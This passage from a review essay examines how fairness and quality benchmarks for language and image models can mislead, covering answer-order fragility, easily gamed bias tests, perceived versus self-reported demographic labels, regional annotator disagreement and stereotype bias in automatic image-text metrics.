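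Ross has found similar fragility in tests unrelated to fairness. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), Gupta, Pantoja, Ross and colleagues shuffled the answers in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge. The share of questions that each of ten models got right both before and after shuffling was between 6.2% and 27.2% lower than the model's original score. This share can never exceed the original score, so some drop was almost inevitable, but its size shows how much a model depends on the order of the answers. The work on shortening benchmarks, *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), is more reassuring. Removing 69% of the science test ARC lowered the best model's score from 93.9% to 83.0% but hardly changed the ranking of models. The better agreement with human preferences came mostly from ARC, where the correlation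 rose from 0.783 to 0.845. On CommonsenseQA, it fell slightly.

### Can a careful test still miss the point?

Hall and colleagues tried to make tests more reliable by controlling them more tightly. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, argue that many tests are too far removed from real use. They compared a standard test with three tasks that people give to chatbots: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and writing exercises for people learning English. The standard test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measures whether a male or a female word is more likely to come next.

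They scored nine models on 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female, using three metrics. Skew is the average lead of men over women, neutrality is the average size of the gap in either direction, and stereotype is how far the gaps follow the usual pattern. The choice of metric matters a great deal. A model that made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, and followed the same pattern for the other occupations, would have a skew of zero, which looks perfect, but the worst possible scores on neutrality and stereotype.

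The standard test did not predict bias in the realistic tasks, and using it to choose the least biased model worked no better than choosing at random. For example, an earlier version of *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three sizes of Llama 2. The middle size looked least biased on all three short tests, but in only two of the nine combinations of metric and realistic task, where a random choice would be right in three on average.

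The realistic tasks were also largely unrelated to each other, so a tester cannot solve the problem by replacing an artificial test with a single realistic one. Lum and colleagues conclude that each use may need its own evaluation. Their evidence covers only gender and occupations, and with nine models a correlation must be at least about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate link. Still, a tester who followed every recommendation from Hall and colleagues could get a sound result for one task and learn little about another.

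Models can also easily pass standard tests without becoming fairer. Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, studied BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes that *Melange* later turned into pictures. A base version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 79.9%. With one worked example in the prompt, it scored 99.0%, while the version its developer had trained to follow instructions scored 96.1%. The researchers found that such gains on BBQ do not make a model fairer.

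Many fairness tests check whether a model picks the same job candidate after the candidates' races are swapped. *FairStress*, released in October 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, also checks how easily someone can talk the model out of its choice. It has 300 scenarios in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. One version of a scenario might add that a senior leader prefers candidate B, while a matching version makes the same case for candidate A. Combining these versions with different ways of indicating identity, from a name to an explicit label, produces more than 13 million test cases.

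Ai2 tested open models as well as Claude and GPT models. Without demographic information, the models behaved almost identically across matched versions. As identity became more explicit, the same argument could be more or less persuasive depending on which group it favoured. Two models that make the same final choices may therefore differ in how easily an argument can change those choices. This supports the view of Ross and her co-authors that a single score is not enough.

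FairStress uses the same kind of control as the fixed ratio of photographs, because its matched arguments differ only in whom they favour. It also shares a limitation with the fairscore. Ai2 defines fairness as equal treatment and notes that someone who wants to correct for past discrimination might reasonably prefer a minority candidate when all else is equal. FairStress would count that preference as bias.

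## Whose judgement do the labels and scores record?

To compare men and women in existing photo collections, Hall and colleagues had to infer people's gender from captions and tags. For FACET, Gustafson and colleagues instead trained annotators to look at each person and record what they saw. These labels are much more detailed, but they still come from strangers. Evaluating image generators raises a similar problem, because a person or a program has to judge what each image shows.

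### How FACET's annotators labelled people

FACET contains 31,702 photographs and 49,551 labelled people. The photographs come from SA-1B, a huge collection Meta built for a model that outlines objects. The researchers searched its captions for 52 kinds of person, such as nurses, guitarists and backpackers. Annotators then drew a box around each person who fitted a category and recorded details such as hair type, tattoos and lighting.

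For gender presentation, annotators chose among more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female attributes and attributes outside the gender binary. For age, they chose among three groups, divided at 25 and 65. They could also say they couldn't tell. The researchers left out race because it is not clearly visible and because earlier research had found that racial misclassification distresses people.

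The researchers took more care with skin tone than with the other traits. Lighting affects how dark a person looks, and an annotator's own skin tone can affect the judgement too, so three annotators labelled each person. Each picked at least two neighbouring tones from the ten on the Monk scale. The researchers published the combined counts instead of settling on one answer, so skin tone is the only trait with a record of how the annotators disagreed. If one annotator picks tones 4 and 5 and the other two pick 5 and 6, the record shows tone 4 once, tone 5 three times and tone 6 twice.

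According to the main text, the annotators lived in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan. An appendix adds Spain. To qualify, they had to label a set of sample photographs, and their labels had to be close enough to the researchers' own. This test screens out careless work, but it may also screen out people with a different idea of what looks stereotypically male. To some extent, then, the labels record the researchers' judgement as well as the annotators'.

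### What gaps did they find?

Gustafson and colleagues compared groups by recall (the true positive rate). They avoided measures that count false positives, because when a model detects a person where there is none, the error can't be assigned to any group. Recall also doesn't depend on prevalence, unlike the average precision used in the zero-shot study.

CLIP's recall was 21.7 points higher for dancers whom annotators perceived as having more stereotypically female attributes, and 16.4 points higher for gardeners perceived as having more stereotypically male ones.

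The researchers also tested Faster R-CNN, a model that draws boxes around people. They measured how well each box matched the annotator's by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. When a match of 50% was enough, the model found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. When they required 75%, it found 85.0% and 80.4%.

They then combined skin tone with hair type. These are the recall figures at the stricter standard:

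| Hair type | People in FACET | Three lightest tones | Three darkest tones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | about 1,000 | 87.8% | 77.5% | 10.3 |
| Dreadlocks | 296 | 94.8% | 85.7% | 9.1 |
| Coily | 458 | 87.3% | 80.9% | 6.4 |
| Curly | 761 | 84.7% | 83.7% | 1.0 |
| Wavy | about 9,000 | 85.5% | 84.8% | 0.7 |
| Straight | about 19,000 | 84.8% | 85.6% | −0.8 |

The skin tone gap almost disappears for wavy and straight hair, which testing by skin tone alone would not show. But the large gaps are all in the less common hair types. The 296 people with dreadlocks include every skin tone, so the comparison involves fewer than that. The published table gives no margins of error, and some of these gaps could be due to chance. At the looser standard, there was practically no gap for dreadlocks (97.9% and 98.1%), so the model found these people but drew less exact boxes around those with darker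 skin.

Small numbers are an even bigger problem for people outside the gender binary, because annotators perceived only 95 people that way. When evaluating CLIP, the researchers compared two groups within a category only if each had at least 50 examples. With 95 people spread over 52 categories, this group will rarely reach that minimum.

### Should people label themselves?

For its earlier Casual Conversations collections, Meta paid people to talk on camera and asked them to give their own age and gender, though annotators still judged their skin tone. The first collection has about 3,000 people in 45,000 videos, and the second has about 5,600 people in 26,000 videos. The second also asked people about other things, including disability.

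One argument for perceived labels is that a vision model receives only the picture. If a car's camera fails to detect a pedestrian in poor light, how dark the person looks in the image matters, not how the person identifies. People who discriminate often act on appearance too. Perceived labels also let researchers use ordinary photographs of people they can no longer ask to describe themselves. Self-description is not always more accurate, either. Gustafson and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to classify even their own skin tone.

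The main argument against these labels is that annotators cannot see a person's identity and may get it wrong, and misgendering someone is itself a harm. Everyone who uses FACET also inherits its three options for gender presentation, and people who fit none of them drop out of the results. The labels are also somewhat circular, because annotators judged gender by stereotypical attributes, presumably including hair and clothes. A gap in results between "male" and "female" gardeners may therefore partly reflect differences in how they dress.

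Gustafson and colleagues agree that self-identification is preferable, but they were adapting existing photographs, so they needed outside annotators. To reduce bias, they trained the annotators and avoided labels taken from captions or classifiers. They accept that their categories risk erasing some genders and ages. More categories would represent more people, but each would contain fewer examples and give weaker statistics.

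This is a good answer to the worry about careless labels, but well-trained annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong about a person's identity. FACET can show that a model works less well for people who look dark-skinned, but to find out whether it works less well for transgender people, a tester would have to ask people how they identify.

In *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2024), Lui, Chia, Ross and colleagues tried a third approach. They generated pictures of people in various occupations, then edited each picture to change the person's perceived race. Vision-language models misidentified the occupation more often in the images generated with non-Caucasian labels. Editing one picture several times controls for the background much better than comparing unrelated photographs. But the group label here records what the researchers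 asked an image generator to draw, and the generator may reproduce stereotypes of how each group looks.

### Who decides what a place looks like?

*DIG In* (2023) measured such stereotypes indirectly, by comparing generated images of everyday objects with real photographs from different regions. Its three indicators are realism, the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones; diversity, the share of real images that have a similar generated image; and consistency, which uses CLIP to check that the requested object is there. Hall, Ross and colleagues found less realism and diversity for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. Naming a region in the prompt reduced diversity and consistency. Newer generators had better image quality but represented the world's regions less well.

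All three indicators are automatic, so the next step was to ask people. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell, Ross and colleagues collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The annotated images showed six things found in all three regions: bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs, and two image generators produced the rest. One person from each region judged each image.

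Locals were more likely than outsiders to accept real photographs from their region as typical of it, including plain ones with few local features. With generated images the pattern was mixed, and outsiders often accepted stereotypes that locals rejected, such as rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa, simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, and meat and potatoes for Europe. In a follow-up survey, an annotator in Southeast Asia said they looked for places that were "classy or elegant" when judging whether a background was European. Another said they searched Google for pictures, which can also bring in stereotypes from the web.

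The annotators even disagreed about whether the object was in the image. Those in Southeast Asia saw no storefront in some of the generated "storefronts in Southeast Asia" where people elsewhere did.

Automatic scores matched these judgements better on some questions than on others. To check whether an image contained the right object, the researchers used CLIP's similarity score between the image and the object's name. When the score was above a threshold of 0.21 to 0.25, depending on the source of the images, the object was nearly always there. This method worked equally well for annotators in all three regions.

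Comparing the image with the name of a region worked much worse. Generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which tended to be heavily stereotyped, could score two to five points higher than real photographs or generated images of Europe. A developer who used this score to improve a generator could make its images more stereotyped.

The researchers recommend asking people both inside and outside a region, and telling them whether to apply a fixed definition or their own view. They also advise against reducing the answers to a majority vote. In a vote among their three annotators, two outsiders could overrule the only local.

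Their own design has a similar weakness. Each image had one annotator per region, so it is hard to tell a regional difference from a personal one in any single case, though patterns over thousands of images are more reliable. The researchers also dropped annotators who recognised fewer than 90% of the objects in real photographs. Most of these annotators had probably misunderstood the task, but the rule could also exclude someone with a different idea of a cooking pot, which is the kind of difference the researchers were looking for.

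### Can a program do the judging?

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers often use automatic scores instead. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross and three colleagues at Meta examined four scores for how well an image matches its prompt. CLIPScore compares CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt. TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions, such as whether there is a dog and whether it is purple. A second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. DSG works similarly, but if the image has no dog, it gives no credit for the dog's colour. VPEval uses small programs that can also use tools such as an object detector.

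None of the four scores met all the requirements described earlier. They all responded to the text, but the evidence that they responded enough to the image was mixed. The three question-based scores also failed to resist known shortcuts. The correct answer to their questions is usually "yes" or the first option, and question-answering models tend to give those answers anyway. The researchers point out that a program that always printed "yes" could score highly.

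They tested this by giving the questions to a language model that could not see the image, and it scored only slightly lower than the models that could. But when they replaced the image with a random one, the scores fell sharply. The question-based scores can therefore detect an image unrelated to the prompt, but a high score is weak evidence that the details are right.

Their finding that the scores hardly correlated with what they call visual properties is less convincing, because they calculated these properties from the words of the prompt, for example by how easily a word brings a picture to mind. We can therefore learn little from it about whether a metric uses the image itself. The study also left out every prompt that mentions people, so it cannot show whether the metrics score groups differently.

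In *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025), Chen, Ross and colleagues replaced the chain of models with a single one. In their August 2026 revision, the same model writes the prompts and scores the images. The score, called VQAScore, is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

On 800 images that people had rated, the best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings, compared with 0.57 for DSG, 0.46 for TIFA and 0.28 for CLIPScore. Using only 20 prompts, this model also ranked eight image generators in much the same order as three standard benchmarks, which used 553 to 2,100 prompts each. On average, its ranking matched a benchmark's on about four in five pairs of generators.

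This is a clear improvement, but those benchmarks also use automatic scores, so matching them is not the same as matching human judgement. A model may also write prompts that it is good at checking, a risk that Chen and colleagues acknowledge and have not ruled out. An overall correlation with human ratings also doesn't show whose ratings the score matches when people in different places disagree.

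### Do the scores favour stereotypes?

In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested whether a familiar-looking image can score higher than a correct one. One prompt describes an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. They paired an image that shows a less stereotypical person and the correct desk with one that shows a more stereotypical person but gets a detail wrong. A good metric should score the first image higher.

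In the pairs about religion, nationality and sexual orientation, the majority of human judges chose the correct image 86% of the time. VQAScore did so 47% of the time, GPT-5 51% and CLIPScore 28%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

CLIPScore's result strongly suggests a bias towards the stereotype, because a metric that was merely insensitive to the number of books should score near 50%. The results for VQAScore and GPT-5 are harder to interpret, since insensitivity to that detail could explain them. They are still a warning for anyone who relies on such scores, including Chen and colleagues, although Roy and colleagues did not test the larger models that Chen's team used.

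Roy and colleagues also trained their own metric, which chose the correct image in 91% of these pairs. Its agreement with the human judges, after correcting for chance, was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The figure is low partly because, when two judges both choose the correct image nearly every time, the correction counts most of their agreement as chance. The researchers present the metric as a first step, not as a general replacement.

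The human judges were six researchers and graduate students, and the study's researchers acknowledge that some of the stereotypes may be Western. Pictures can only give cues about religion or sexual orientation, so even the "correct" images depend on what an image generator drew for each group and what two other models accepted as a match.

*Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) introduces IRIS, a fairness test for models that both interpret and generate images. An automatic annotator supplies labels, and the researchers acknowledge that it may add noise and bias of its own. They caution against "treating demographic labels as ground truth". Gustafson and colleagues had avoided automatic labels because of such biases, but they only had to label one fixed set of photographs. Anyone testing image generators needs labels for every new batch of images, which makes human annotation much more expensive.

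A cheaper option is to have people check a sample. A trained evaluator reviewed 900 of the images that Roy and colleagues had filtered automatically, and for 14% of them disagreed with the models about whether to keep the image.
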